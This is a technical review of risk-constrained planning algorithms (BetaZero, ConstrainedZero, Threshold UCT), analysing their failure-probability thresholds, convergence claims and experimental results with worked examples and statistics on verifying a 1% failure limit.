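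BetaZero summarises the particles by the mean and standard deviation of each state variable. The network's policy and value heads receive only these numbers, while the search uses all the particles. In a task where the agent has to find out where it is, a network that received only the means learned poorly, because the means don't show whether the agent knows its position or is guessing.

Every belief update moves every particle, so a search can afford far fewer simulations than in Go. On one problem, choosing where to drill for minerals, BetaZero used 100 per decision. With so few simulations, the visit counts partly reflect exploration, so Moss and colleagues weight them by the values that the search found:

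$$\pi(b,a) \propto \left(\frac{e^{Q(b,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(b,a')}} \cdot \frac{N(b,a)}{\sum_{a'} N(b,a')}\right)^{1/\tau}.$$

Suppose one action has 60 visits and a value of 0.2, and another has 40 visits and a value of 0.9. With $\tau = 1$, the first gets a probability of 43% and the second 57%. Visit counts alone would make the first more likely. The planner also applies progressive widening to both actions and beliefs, and draws new actions from the policy head to try promising ones early.

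On Rocksample with a 20 × 20 grid and 20 rocks, BetaZero scored 13.09 on average, against 11.66 for the best of the other planners. Its policy head scored only 2.03 without search, so search was essential on this problem. With 15 rocks, BetaZero matched AdaOPS, a planner that relies on hand-designed bounds on the value. These bounds take too long to compute for 20 rocks.

BetaZero still maximises a single number, so a user can limit failures only by tuning a penalty.

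### The failure head

ConstrainedZero gives BetaZero's network a third output, $p = F_\theta(b)$, the estimated probability of failure from belief $b$ onwards. After each training run, every belief along the way gets a label $e$, which is 1 if the run failed at that step or later and 0 if it didn't. The training loss gains the term

$$-e \log p - (1-e)\log(1-p).$$

If 3 of 200 runs that pass through similar beliefs fail, this term is lowest at $p = 0.015$, so the head learns the frequency of failure. RAlph's table estimated the same frequency by averaging.

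The labels come from training runs with sampled actions, so the head estimates the failure rate of the exploring agent, not the deployed one.

The tree search, called Δ-MCTS, stores a failure estimate $F(b,a)$ next to the value $Q(b,a)$ of every action. Suppose an action fails immediately with probability $p$ and leads to a belief with a predicted failure probability of $p'$. The backup then sends

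$$p + \delta\,(1-p)\,p'$$

up the tree, and $F(b,a)$ is the running mean of these numbers. With $p = 0.01$, $p' = 0.05$ and $\delta = 1$, the result is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595. This is slightly less than the sum of the two risks, because a run that fails at both steps counts as only one failed run.

The paper derives this formula by assuming that failing now and failing later are independent. The formula holds without this assumption if $p'$ describes only runs that have survived so far, but the belief may still include states in which the run has already failed. Suppose a hidden valve has a 1% chance of leaking, and a leak makes every step a failure. The true risk over two steps is 1%. If the belief doesn't change after the first step, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, or 1.99%. This overestimate makes the agent too cautious.

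A factor $\delta$ below 1 can cause the opposite error, because it discounts future risk and so understates the probability of failure. The running mean also includes simulations that tried poor actions to explore, a weakness it shares with CC-POMCP's cost averages.

At every node, the search chooses among the actions whose failure estimate is low enough:

$$\arg\max_a\; \bar{Q}(b,a) + c\,P_\theta(b,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(b)}}{1+N(b,a)} \quad\text{subject to}\quad F(b,a) \le \Delta'(b),$$

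where $\bar{Q}$ is the value rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and $\Delta'(b)$ is a threshold for this belief. The paper calls the rule chance-constrained PUCT, or CC-PUCT. The same restriction applies when the agent picks its real action at the root.

RAlph's search did not account for risk, and a linear programme applied the constraint afterwards. CC-PUCT stops visiting an action when its estimated risk is too high, so the policy head doesn't learn to prefer it. But an action that isn't visited gets no new risk estimates. If its first estimate was too high, a fixed threshold would exclude it for the rest of the search.

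### A threshold that moves

Suppose the limit is 0.01 and the search has tried three actions, with failure estimates of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30. A fixed limit would rule out all three. CC-POMCP's simple baseline acted at random whenever this happened.

ConstrainedZero instead gives every belief its own threshold $\Delta(b)$, which starts at Δ. Each time the search updates the failure estimate of an action, it also updates the threshold:

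$$\Delta(b) \leftarrow \Delta(b) + \eta\,(\text{err} - \Delta), \qquad \text{err} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F(b,a) > \Delta(b),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With Δ = 0.01, each estimate above the threshold raises the threshold by $0.99\eta$, and each estimate at or below it lowers the threshold by $0.01\eta$. One increase therefore cancels 99 decreases. If nothing else changes, the threshold settles where about 1% of the estimates in the search exceed it.

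The planner then clips $\Delta(b)$ to the range between the lowest and the highest failure estimate among the actions tried so far. In the example, clipping raises the threshold to 0.02 at once, and the least risky action becomes available. Finally, the threshold that the search applies is

$$\Delta'(b) = \max\{\Delta, \Delta(b)\}.$$

The adapted limit never drops below Δ, the limit the user set, so the adaptation can loosen that limit but can't tighten it. This means it can't compensate for a failure head that underestimates every risk by half.

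The step size $\eta$ determines how fast the threshold loosens. On the localisation task described below, larger steps led to higher returns and more failures, and the researchers settled on $\eta = 10^{-5}$. At this value, a thousand breaches in a row would raise the threshold only from 0.01 to about 0.02. The small steps therefore hardly matter in a search of ordinary length, and most of the adjustment must come from clipping. In effect, if every action is over the limit, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, much as RAMCP and RAlph do. The experiments switch clipping and small steps on or off together, so they don't measure how much each contributes.

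### What conformal inference guarantees

The update rule comes from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), a statistics paper about making forecasts with reliable error margins even when the data change over time. One of its examples predicts a range for a stock's volatility on the next day, which should contain the true value on 90% of days. The method widens the next range after a miss and narrows it slightly after a hit.

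If α is the target miss rate, $\alpha_1$ the starting setting and γ the step size, they prove that after $T$ days

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

The proof is short. Every miss moves the setting one way and every hit moves it the other. The setting can never leave a range slightly wider than 0 to 1, because at one end the forecast covers everything and can't miss, and at the other it covers nothing and must miss. Over a long period, the effects of hits and misses on the setting must therefore balance. With Gibbs and Candès's values, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the miss rate over 5,000 days is within 3.6 percentage points of the target, whatever the market does. As *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes, this is weaker than the usual guarantee in conformal inference because it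 holds only on average over the whole stream of data.

The ConstrainedZero paper cites this theorem as proof that $\Delta(b)$ converges to the desired target. But the theorem is about how often misses occur, and while a miss in a stock forecast is an event in the market, a miss in Δ-MCTS is a comparison between two numbers inside the search tree, regardless of whether any real run failed. Suppose every available action has a true risk of 30% and the failure head estimates this perfectly. The threshold moves to 0.30 and no estimate exceeds it, so the share of misses is below 1% even though the agent fails in 30% of its runs.

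Widening a forecast's range makes the forecast more cautious, whereas loosening a safety threshold permits more dangerous actions.

The theorem guarantees very little here, even if it is read as a statement about estimates. With $\eta = 10^{-5}$ and 1,000 visits to a belief, the bound is about 99, but a difference between two frequencies can't exceed 1. The bound would fall to one percentage point only after almost 10 million visits. Gibbs and Candès also warn that a very small step makes their method behave like one with a fixed setting. The clipping also changes the sum that the proof depends on.

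The adaptation rule therefore doesn't bound the policy's failure rate. The researchers concede that adapting the threshold while planning with approximations may cause deviations from the target, and that a fixed threshold wouldn't guarantee safety either. Protection depends on accurate failure estimates, which can be checked only by experiment.

### Localisation, aircraft and carbon storage

The first test, LightDark, is a localisation task. The agent moves along a line and can go up by one, go down by one or stop. Its goal is to stop within 1 of the origin, but its position readings are very noisy except near a light at position 10. Succeeding earns 100 points, discounted by the time taken, and stopping anywhere else is a failure. The agent therefore has to decide whether to move away from the origin, towards the light, to find out where it is.

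In the second test, an aircraft must avoid another one. It can change its vertical speed by 5 metres per second up or down, or do nothing. A run fails if the two are within 50 metres of each other in altitude when they meet. The agent loses 1 point for its first alert and for reversing an earlier manoeuvre. The third test is a simplified model of storing carbon dioxide underground. The agent can drill, take measurements, change the injection rate or end the project. It earns rewards for trapped gas, and any leak counts as a failure.

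The limit was 1% for the first two tasks and 5% for the third. Each table entry gives the failure rate and the average return over 100 runs.

| Version | LightDark | Aircraft | Carbon storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 1%, 13.07 | 0%, −0.74 | 5%, 2.62 |
| Fixed threshold, no adaptation | 66%, 27.47 | 3%, −1.00 | 69%, 6.18 |
| Search without a network | 1%, 1.86 | 32%, 0.00 | 100%, 6.87 |
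| Policy head only | 1%, 12.88 | 0%, −0.86 | 6%, 2.45 |
| Value head only | 72%, 28.00 | 16%, −0.20 | 38%, 4.27 |
| Failure head only | 80%, 0.05 | 0%, −1.62 | 0%, 0.00 |

The full method's observed failure rate is at or below the limit in all three tasks. In each task, it also has the highest return among the versions that meet the limit.

In LightDark, the agent that used only its value head succeeded in 28% of runs and earned 28.00 on average. That is exactly 100 points per success, so it must have stopped immediately every time it succeeded. The version without adaptation earned about 81 points per success, so it also stopped very early. ConstrainedZero earned about 13 points per success because the long walk to the light and back uses up most of the reward. Its average return is lower in exchange for failing in 1% of runs instead of about 70%.

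In the aircraft task, the search without a network never issued an alert, and 32 of its 100 runs ended in a near collision, roughly the same rate as doing nothing. In the storage task, the same search leaked gas in every run. The adaptive threshold was active in both tasks, so it gives no protection without a reliable estimate of the risk.

### What the ablations show

Removing adaptation raised the failure rate on LightDark from 1% to 66%. The researchers attribute this to the fixed limit, which can't respond to the outcomes of the agent's actions. The printed selection rule suggests a simpler explanation, because it multiplies an action's score by 0 if the action is over the limit. When all actions are over the limit, every score is 0 and the choice no longer depends on risk. A new network will often put every action over a 1% limit, so the agent trains on runs full of arbitrary choices,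 which keeps the failure estimates high. If so, a fixed limit might have worked just as well with a rule to take the least risky action when all are over the limit, but the paper doesn't test this version.

The agent that used only the failure head looked one step ahead and always took the action with the lowest predicted risk, yet it failed in 80% of LightDark runs, more often than any other version. It earned almost nothing in the remaining runs, so it evidently wandered for a long time. It probably reached beliefs that rarely occurred in training, where some of the head's predictions were far too low, and choosing the lowest prediction then favored the actions whose risk was most underestimated. Gao and colleagues measured the same kind of bias in other constrained learners. The head is apparently accurate only near the routes that the trained policy takes, so a designer can't simply reuse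 it as a safety monitor for a different agent.

The policy head alone did nearly as well as the full method. On LightDark it scored 12.88 against 13.07, with standard errors of 0.46 and 0.42, so the difference could easily be due to chance, as could the difference on carbon storage. Search clearly improved the return only in the aircraft task, from −0.86 to −0.74, with standard errors of 0.02 and 0.03. Search still matters during training, because the policy head learns by imitating it. After training, a user could often skip search to save computing time, but would lose the explicit check on risk before each action.

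Results in *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, October 2026) suggest that this is typical of LightDark. They tested BETS, a related learner without a constraint. With the light at position 10, its policy head scored 13.88 and its search scored 13.01. They suggest that the tree stays shallow because every simulated observation is new. A single search then mostly compares a few noisy value estimates, while the policy head has averaged over many searches. On Rocksample with 20 rocks, however, search raised BETS's return from 13.91 to 14.97. ConstrainedZero's three tasks may therefore understate the value of searching after training.

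### The comparison with a penalty

The researchers also trained BetaZero on LightDark with penalties for failure ranging from 10 to 1,000 points. Each penalty gives one pair of failure rate and return, and the pairs form a Pareto curve. ConstrainedZero's result lies above this curve, and its results varied less than BetaZero's. In the aircraft task, ConstrainedZero met the limit earlier in training than BetaZero.

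The comparison shows that the penalised agent trained less well, not that constraints allow better policies than penalties. No agent can perform above the true Pareto curve, and a perfect learner with a fixed penalty would always reach it, so BetaZero's points must lie below the curve, at least near a failure rate of 1%. BetaZero may have trained less well because a rare penalty of several hundred points makes the returns vary widely and the value head harder to train, whereas ConstrainedZero predicts failures with a separate head.

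With ConstrainedZero, the user can specify a failure rate of 1% and train once, instead of training with many penalties and picking the best result. ConstrainedZero also has settings that affect the failure rate, above all η. But the researchers chose η on LightDark and used the same value for the results on all three tasks, whereas the right penalty depends on the scale of each task's rewards.

### How many runs it takes to check a 1% limit

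The table's failure rates are less certain than they look. ConstrainedZero failed once in 100 LightDark runs, which the paper reports as 0.01 ± 0.01, but the usual standard error formula is misleading with so few failures. An exact 95% confidence interval for one failure in 100 runs is 0.03% to 5.4%, so the true rate could be more than five times the limit. For the aircraft, the paper reports 0.00 ± 0.00, but the formula gives a standard error of zero whenever there are no failures, even after two runs. For the five leaks in the storage task, the interval is 1.6% to 11.3%, and the limit is 5%.

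To show that a failure rate is below 1%, a tester can ask how likely the observed result would be if the rate were exactly 1%. The probability of no failure in $n$ runs would be $0.99^n$. It first drops below 5% at $n = 299$:

$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495.$$

A test of about 300 runs without a failure therefore supports the claim with 95% confidence. Each failure during the test makes it longer.

| Failures in the test | Runs needed to show a rate below 1% |
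|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The tester has to fix the number of tests in advance. If the tester runs 299 tests, sees one failure and then continues to 473, the agent gets two chances to pass, and the probability of a false pass rises above 5%.

An agent that uses its whole allowance has a true failure rate of exactly 1%, so it can't reliably pass a test for a rate below 1%, however many runs the test includes. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% gets through 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% does so 74% of the time. Someone who needs proof that the failure rate is below 1% should therefore plan with a much smaller Δ or do several thousand runs.

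These calculations assume that the runs are independent tests of one trained agent. Retraining with a different random seed can change the failure rate, and 100 runs of one network don't measure that variation, so a retrained network may need its own test. When Solinas and colleagues trained BetaZero three times on a version of Pac-Man with hidden ghosts, its average return was 40.87, with a standard error of 3.26 across the three trainings.

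A few thousand runs of a simulated task take little computing time, so the paper's small samples would be easy to enlarge. But counting failures becomes impractical when the limit on failure probability is very small or each run takes hours. Moss addressed this problem in his 2025 doctoral thesis at Stanford. After ConstrainedZero, the thesis presents a separate method that estimates a finished system's failure probability by fitting a statistical model to the results of earlier simulations.

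### The same threshold before every decision

The trained agent always takes its top-rated action, so its policy is deterministic. If its estimates are accurate, it earns 2 instead of 4 in the two-action example.

Each new search also starts with the full Δ, regardless of the risks the agent has already taken. The harm is limited because $F(b,a)$ includes future risk. Suppose the agent can take two optional gambles in one run, each with a failure probability of 0.8%, under a limit of 1%. If the failure head has learned that the agent will accept the second gamble, the first has an estimated total risk of 0.008 + 0.992 × 0.008, or 1.59%, and the search rejects it. The agent then takes only the second gamble and stays within the limit. In general, if every estimate is exact and some action is always within the limit, applying Δ at every belief keeps the failure probability of the whole run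 within Δ.

The protection fails if the first risk is unavoidable. Suppose a drone has to take off in a wind that causes a crash 0.8% of the time. It can then choose between a safe route and a short cut that adds another 0.8% risk. Before take-off, the estimated total is 1.59%, but there is no alternative, so the threshold loosens and the drone takes off. In the air, the next search starts with a new limit of 1%, which allows the short cut. The drone crashes in 1.59% of runs, although the safe route would have kept the rate at 0.8%. A planner that tracked the remaining threshold would have had only about 0.2% left after take-off and would have rejected the short cut.

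The failure head can also lag behind the policy. If it trained on runs where the agent always declined the second gamble, it will estimate the first gamble's failure probability at 0.8%, and the search will accept both gambles until the head has trained on new runs.

In other situations, the same rule leaves part of the allowed risk unused. Like Vulcan, ConstrainedZero rejects a 2% risk of failure under a 1% limit even if only half of all runs face it.

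### Beliefs that look the same to the network

ConstrainedZero's failure head takes the same input as BetaZero's other heads, a summary of the belief that consists mostly of means and standard deviations. Solinas and colleagues show how much information such a summary can lose. For example, suppose two cells may each contain an object. Under one belief, exactly one cell is occupied, with equal probability for each. Under another, both or neither are occupied, with equal probability. Each cell has a 50% chance of being occupied under both beliefs, so the means and standard deviations are identical.

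Now suppose an action fails if both cells are occupied. Its risk is 0 under the first belief and 50% under the second, but the failure head has to output the same value for both. If the two beliefs are equally common in training, that value will be 25%. The agent will then reject a safe action in one case and underestimate the risk by half in the other, and more training data can't correct this.

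BETS replaces the summary with a list of numbers that a second network learns to compute from the particles. The list must contain enough information to generate new particles that match the belief, including how the variables depend on each other. Solinas and colleagues compared it with BetaZero, training each learner three times and testing each trained network in 900 runs. The table shows average returns.

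| Task | BetaZero | BETS |
|---|---|---|
| LightDark, light at 10 | 14.43 | 13.01 |
| Rocksample, 20 rocks | 11.30 | 14.97 |
| Pac-Man with hidden ghosts, medium maze | 40.87 | 78.08 |

BetaZero's summary of means and variances is good enough on LightDark, where the belief concerns a single number. In the Pac-Man game, a ghost may be in any of several corridors, and its average position can lie in a wall between them. Solinas and colleagues trained value networks on the summary and on the learned list, using the same games. The networks predicted returns better from the learned list, even though the summary came from 16 times as many particles. On Rocksample, Solinas and colleagues instead blame the way BetaZero repeatedly copies its most likely particles and drops the others, which leaves only a few distinct ones after many updates.

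Copying particles is especially risky for a failure estimate. If 1% of the belief lies on dangerous states, about five of 500 particles represent them. Once those five drop out, the planner assigns the danger a probability of zero, unless the task's own randomness recreates it. The LightDark agent used 500 particles, which is plenty for a position on a line. The carbon storage model is a harder case. Its network takes 510 inputs, which describe the rock point by point but not how neighbouring points vary together. The BETS results suggest a remedy, but BETS has no failure head, so they don't show whether the remedy works for constrained agents.

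## Threshold UCT, 2024: tracking the whole trade-off between cost and reward

Threshold UCT (T-UCT) is a planner from the same year as ConstrainedZero but, unlike it, carries the remaining threshold from step to step. At every node of its search tree, T-UCT also estimates how much reward the agent could earn under every possible threshold. Kurečka and colleagues at Masaryk University posted it in December 2024 and presented it at AAAI in 2025.

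T-UCT uses no neural network. It limits expected total cost, which can include a failure probability, and returns stochastic policies. If it has only a simulator, it estimates the transition probabilities from sampled outcomes.

The design responds to two weaknesses in the 2018 planners. CC-POMCP uses one weight λ on cost at a time, and until that weight is right, its simulations follow a policy that is too cautious or too reckless. RAMCP ignores cost until the search is over, so its tree may contain few good safe plans. T-UCT stores the whole trade-off between cost and reward and uses it to direct the search, so it does not need to find λ.

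### A curve at every node

A pair $(c, r)$ is achievable from a node if some policy starting there has expected cost at most $c$ and expected reward at least $r$. The upper edge of the set of achievable pairs is the Pareto curve. In a finite problem it consists of straight pieces, so the planner only has to store the corners, called vertices. In the two-action example, these are (0, 2) for the safe action and (0.04, 10) for the risky one.

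AlphaZero's backup passes one number up the tree. T-UCT passes up curves. Write $\mathcal{P}(h)$ for the vertices at node $h$ and $\mathcal{P}(h,a)$ for those that remain once the agent has chosen action $a$. If $C(h,a,t)$ and $R(h,a,t)$ are the immediate cost and reward when action $a$ leads to state $t$, then

$$\mathcal{P}(h) = \text{prune}\Big(\bigcup_a \mathcal{P}(h,a)\Big),$$

$$\mathcal{P}(h,a) = \text{prune}\Big(\sum_t T(t \mid h,a)\,\big[(C(h,a,t),\,R(h,a,t)) + (\gamma_C,\gamma)\cdot\mathcal{P}(hat)\big]\Big).$$

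The sum covers every way of picking one vertex from each next state's curve. The discount factors multiply cost and reward separately. Pruning removes any point that a mixture of other points can match or beat.

For example, suppose a harmless action leads to one of two equally likely states. State X offers the two-action choice. In state Y, the agent can either earn 0 with no risk of failure or earn 1 with a failure probability of 0.02.

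| Plan in X | Plan in Y | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Safe | Risky | 0.01 | 1.5 |
| Risky | Safe | 0.02 | 5 |
| Risky | Risky | 0.03 | 5.5 |

An equal mixture of the first and third plans has a cost of 0.01 and a reward of 3, so pruning removes the second plan. The three remaining vertices determine the best achievable reward for every threshold. With Δ = 0.01, the agent can earn a reward of 3, and it should use the entire allowance in X. The slope of the curve there is 4/0.02 = 200, the Lagrange multiplier that CC-POMCP would have to find by trial and error.

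The idea of passing curves up a tree comes from multi-objective planning, where the user has not yet decided how to weight the objectives. According to a survey in *MoFlow* (2026), the first multi-objective tree search, from 2012, kept a single set of trade-offs at the root. Later methods kept a set at every node but assumed that each action's outcome is certain. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree-Search* (Painter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) dropped that assumption. Its planner has to do well for any weighting the user might specify, and the paper measures how much it loses across weightings. On a treasure-hunting benchmark, it scaled better than an exact method with the same computing budget. Kurečka and colleagues describe their backup as similar in spirit, but they add the threshold, which multi-objective planners lack.

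### From a curve to an action

With the curve in hand, choosing an action takes little work. T-UCT finds the two vertices whose costs $c_l$ and $c_h$ lie closest to Δ, one at or below it and the other above. It then plays the action behind the costlier vertex with probability

$$\sigma_h = \frac{\Delta - c_l}{c_h - c_l}$$

and the action behind the cheaper one otherwise. In the two-action example, $\sigma_h$ = 0.01/0.04 = 0.25, the optimal mixture. If every vertex costs more than Δ, the agent takes the action with the lowest expected cost. If every vertex is within Δ, it takes the one with the highest reward.

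The simulations inside the tree choose actions by the same rule, except that each action gets an exploration bonus of

$$\kappa\,\alpha(h)\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a)+1}}.$$

Here κ is a constant and $\alpha(h)$ is the gap between the highest and lowest achievable values at the node. The bonus raises the reward and lowers the cost of all the action's vertices, so a rarely tried action looks better and safer than its results so far. Once the bonuses are small, about a quarter of the simulations in the two-action example go to the risky action. RAlph's search would send most of them there.

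T-UCT starts each new leaf with the cost and reward of one rollout, plus the vertex (0, 0), as if the agent could always continue at no cost. This prevents a few crashes in poor rollouts from making a branch look hopeless. RAMCP instead counts everything unexplored as a failure. Because T-UCT is optimistic, a short search may rely on safe continuations that don't exist.

### Moving the threshold

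After the agent draws its action, T-UCT sets an intermediate threshold equal to the cost of the vertex it drew. In the two-action example, this is 0.04 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one, and the average is 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.01, as before. The risky action itself accounts for all of the 0.04, so if the agent survives, its remaining threshold is 0 and it may take no further risk.

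When the action has several possible outcomes, T-UCT reads from the curve how to divide the intermediate threshold among them. In the example with states X and Y, the plan worth 3 has a cost of 0.02 in X and 0 in Y. The agent therefore gets a threshold of 0.02 if it arrives in X, where it plays the risky action half the time, and 0 if it arrives in Y.

The same calculation would keep the drone with the risky take-off within its 1% limit. After take-off, the drone could take on about 0.2% more risk, so T-UCT would choose the short cut, which adds 0.8%, in about a quarter of flights. The total risk would then be exactly 1%, compared with 1.59% under ConstrainedZero.

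The update needs extra rules when Δ lies outside the range of the curve. If Δ is 0.1 in the two-action example, the agent can always play the risky action and have 0.06 left over. T-UCT keeps this surplus in case its cost estimates are too low, and divides it among the outcomes. In the paper's text, the shares are proportional to each outcome's predicted cost, but the formula, which the proof uses, gives more to outcomes with a lower predicted cost.

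If even the cheapest plan costs too much, T-UCT charges the whole shortfall to whichever outcome occurs:

$$\Delta' = c_t - \frac{c_{\min} - \Delta}{T(t \mid h,a)\,\gamma_C},$$

where $c_{\min}$ is the lowest achievable cost of the action and $c_t$ is the part of that plan's cost that comes after outcome $t$. Suppose Δ = 0.01 and the only action leads to one of two equally likely states, each with a lowest cost of 0.02. The new threshold is 0.02 − 0.01/0.5 = 0. RAlph would instead relax its threshold to 0.02. Both agents take the safest action for now, but they differ if a later search discovers a plan with no risk at all. RAlph could then spend 0.02 on extra reward, while T-UCT would use the discovery to get back within its original limit.

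### What a sound update requires

Kurečka and colleagues prove that their update has two properties. It never raises the threshold on average:

$$\Delta \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\,C(h,a,t) + \gamma_C\,\Delta'\,\big].$$

The new threshold is also achievable whenever the old one was, whatever the outcome. An agent needs both properties. If the threshold can grow on average, the agent may obey it at every step and still exceed the original limit. If it can fall below the lowest achievable cost in one state, the agent will exceed it there without having reduced its cost elsewhere.

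CC-POMCP can set a threshold that the agent cannot meet. The appendix to the T-UCT paper gives an example with Δ = 0.5, in which an action leads with equal probability to one of two states. In the first, the agent can't avoid a cost of 1. In the second, its cost depends on the threshold. To keep the average cost at 0.5, the agent would have to incur no cost in the second state. But CC-POMCP's update depends only on the action, so the threshold is 0.5 in both states. The agent therefore incurs a cost of 0.5 in the second state, and the average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

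Lee and colleagues, who designed CC-POMCP, describe a better rule in their paper. The next threshold should be the current plan's expected cost at the node the agent reaches. The planner can look this up by following the action and then the observation. With an exact plan, the thresholds in the example would be 1 and 0. Their printed algorithm uses the action-only formula instead.

RAMCP has the opposite fault, a threshold that grows on average. Kurečka and colleagues saw this in experiments, where RAMCP ended up ignoring the limit, but they give no worked example. Chatterjee and colleagues' published algorithm shows one way it can happen. If the search finds at least one successful history but can't meet the limit, RAMCP minimises risk and sets the next threshold to 0. If it finds no successful history, RAMCP takes the action with the highest average reward and sets the next threshold to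 1. A limit of 1% then becomes 100% in one step, and it stays there because the algorithm applies the constraint only while the threshold is below 1. The cause may have been different in the T-UCT experiments, which used a version of RAMCP for expected costs. Kurečka and colleagues link the problem in those experiments to underestimated costs.

RAlph's update, which Kurečka and colleagues did not examine, can also raise the average, because Brázdil and colleagues credit every outcome that didn't happen with its lowest achievable risk. To see by how much, let $q(h)$ be the probability of outcome $h$, and let $m$ be the sum of $q(h)$ times the lowest risk over all $n$ outcomes. This is the risk to which the agent is already committed, however carefully it plays from now on. With the corrected version of the printed formula, averaging the new thresholds gives

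$$\sum_h q(h)\,\Delta'(h) = \Delta + (n-1)(\Delta - m).$$

The spare allowance is $\Delta - m$. A sound update divides it among the outcomes, but RAlph gives all of it to each one. If there are two outcomes and both leave a safe option, the threshold doubles on average, so seven such chance events would raise a 1% threshold to 128%.

This does no harm in some problems. The two-action mixture commits the agent to the full 1% at once, so $m = \Delta$ and the average doesn't rise. In the example that Brázdil and colleagues use, one of the two outcomes is failure. An agent that has already failed can't use the inflated threshold, and the surviving agent gets the correct value of 0.2. The flaw also did no visible damage in RAlph's maze tests, where RAlph stayed below its limits. It is dangerous in long runs with many harmless chance events, such as other traffic or changes in the wind.

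### What the convergence theorem covers

The main theorem in the T-UCT paper is that if some policy meets the cost limit Δ, then for every ε > 0 there is a number of simulations per decision that keeps T-UCT's expected cost at or below Δ + ε.

In the proof, the exploration bonus makes the search return to every possible history again and again, so the estimated transition probabilities approach the true ones. Once they are close enough, the two properties of the update extend the convergence result from each step to the next, with a small error each time.

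The theorem does not guarantee any reward. With accurate estimates, a planner that always took the lowest-cost action would also satisfy the theorem, even if it never collected any reward. The paper's claim that T-UCT finds valuable policies therefore depends on experiments.

The theorem also gives no bound on the number of simulations needed. Its proof requires repeated visits to every history up to the last step, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. In the experiments, T-UCT ran about 90 to 1,040 simulations per decision, in runs of 100 or 200 steps.

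### Gridworlds and Manhattan

Kurečka and colleagues compared T-UCT with CC-POMCP and RAMCP on three tasks. In Avoid, a robot collects gold in a maze where its moves may slip sideways and a trap may destroy it, which adds 1 to the cost and ends the run. In SoftAvoid, each step onto a trap adds a small fixed cost and the run continues. Both tasks use 128 random small maps with about 1,000 states each and 64 large ones with about $10^{17}$ states each.

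In Manhattan, a vehicle drives between 250 junctions, with travel times drawn from real traffic data. From time to time, a maintenance request comes in from one of eight places. The vehicle receives a reward of 1 for each accepted request it reaches and incurs a cost of 0.1 if it arrives late, so it has to judge which requests it can serve in time.

Every planner played 300 runs on each configuration, which is a combination of map, threshold and other settings. A planner passes the mean measure of safety on a configuration if its average cost over the 300 runs is at or below Δ. It passes the weak measure if a statistical test can rule out a true expected cost above Δ + 0.05. Each table entry gives the share of configurations passed at the longest time limit, first on the mean measure and then on the weak one.

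| Task | Time per decision | T-UCT | CC-POMCP | RAMCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid, small maps | 25 ms | 78%, 87% | 59%, 64% | 69%, 79% |
| Avoid, large maps | 50 ms | 76%, 94% | 77%, 94% | 40%, 59% |
| SoftAvoid, small maps | 25 ms | 96%, 99% | 92%, 97% | 70%, 90% |
| SoftAvoid, large maps | 50 ms | 81%, 100% | 91%, 100% | 52%, 67% |
| Manhattan | 500 ms | 74%, 100% | 94%, 100% | 25%, 45% |

CC-POMCP looks safest on Manhattan because it refused almost every request. T-UCT earned up to ten times as much reward there. When both RAMCP and T-UCT met the limit on a configuration, they often earned about the same reward, but RAMCP met the limit much less often. With a threshold of 0, all three planners were about equally safe. As the threshold rose, RAMCP fell behind because it could detect whether a plan had any cost but not how much.

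A mean score of 74% is less worrying than it sounds because T-UCT tries to use its whole threshold, and an agent whose true cost is exactly Δ will have a sample average above Δ in about half of all tests. CC-POMCP passes more often partly because it leaves much of its threshold unused. The same effect may explain why T-UCT's mean score on the large SoftAvoid maps fell from 86% to 81% with more time.

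The pattern differs on the large Avoid maps, where T-UCT's mean score rose from 49% with 10 milliseconds per decision to 76% with 50, while CC-POMCP's rose only from 73% to 77%. One would expect extra time to help T-UCT more, because it assumes that unexplored branches have no cost.

T-UCT also got by with fewer simulations on the maps. It ran fewer because updating curves takes longer than updating averages. On the small Avoid maps with a limit of 10 milliseconds, it completed 324 simulations per decision, compared with 954 for CC-POMCP and 2,580 for RAMCP, which overran the limit and took about 26 milliseconds.

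The weak measure is too lenient for tight limits. With Δ = 0.01, an agent that failed in 5% of its runs could pass. The measure is strict at large limits because 300 runs leave a lot of noise. On Avoid, an agent with a true failure rate of exactly 35% would pass a 35% limit only a little over half the time. The experiments used failure limits of 0, 15%, 30% and 35%, so they do not directly test a limit of 1%.

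### What a network would have to predict

T-UCT searches from scratch on every problem, as the planners of 2018 did. A neural network could evaluate its leaves, and Kurečka and colleagues mention a pre-trained predictor as an alternative to rollouts. Their next goal is to learn the Pareto sets, which would make T-UCT a learning algorithm.

Predicting a curve would fix a flaw in RAlph's predictor, which ignores the remaining threshold. In RAlph's example, where each gamble earns 1 and fails half the time, the curve's vertices are (0, 0) for stopping at once, (0.5, 1) for one gamble and, after discounting, (0.75, 1.475) for two. The curve gives the right reward for every decision: 1.19 at a threshold of 0.6, 0.4 at 0.2 and 0 at 0. The policy head would also need the threshold as an input, because the agent should gamble at 0.5 and stop at 0.

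A designer could have the network output the reward at a fixed list of thresholds, or take a threshold as input and return the reward at that threshold. For a 1% limit, the list would need closely spaced entries near 0, since steps of 5% would jump from 0 straight to 5%. With either design, the curve should never fall as the threshold rises, and its slope should never increase. An ordinary network doesn't guarantee these properties, so the designer would have to build them into the network or prune its output.

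Training data are harder to obtain than in AlphaZero. A finished run gives one cost and one reward under one threshold, which is a noisy sample from one point on the curve. The agent would have to train with many thresholds to cover the rest of the curve. The designer could also train the network on the curve that the search computed at the root, much as AlphaZero trains its policy head on visit counts. This provides a complete curve after every decision, but that curve depends on the network's predictions at the leaves, so the designer would still need finished runs to correct it.

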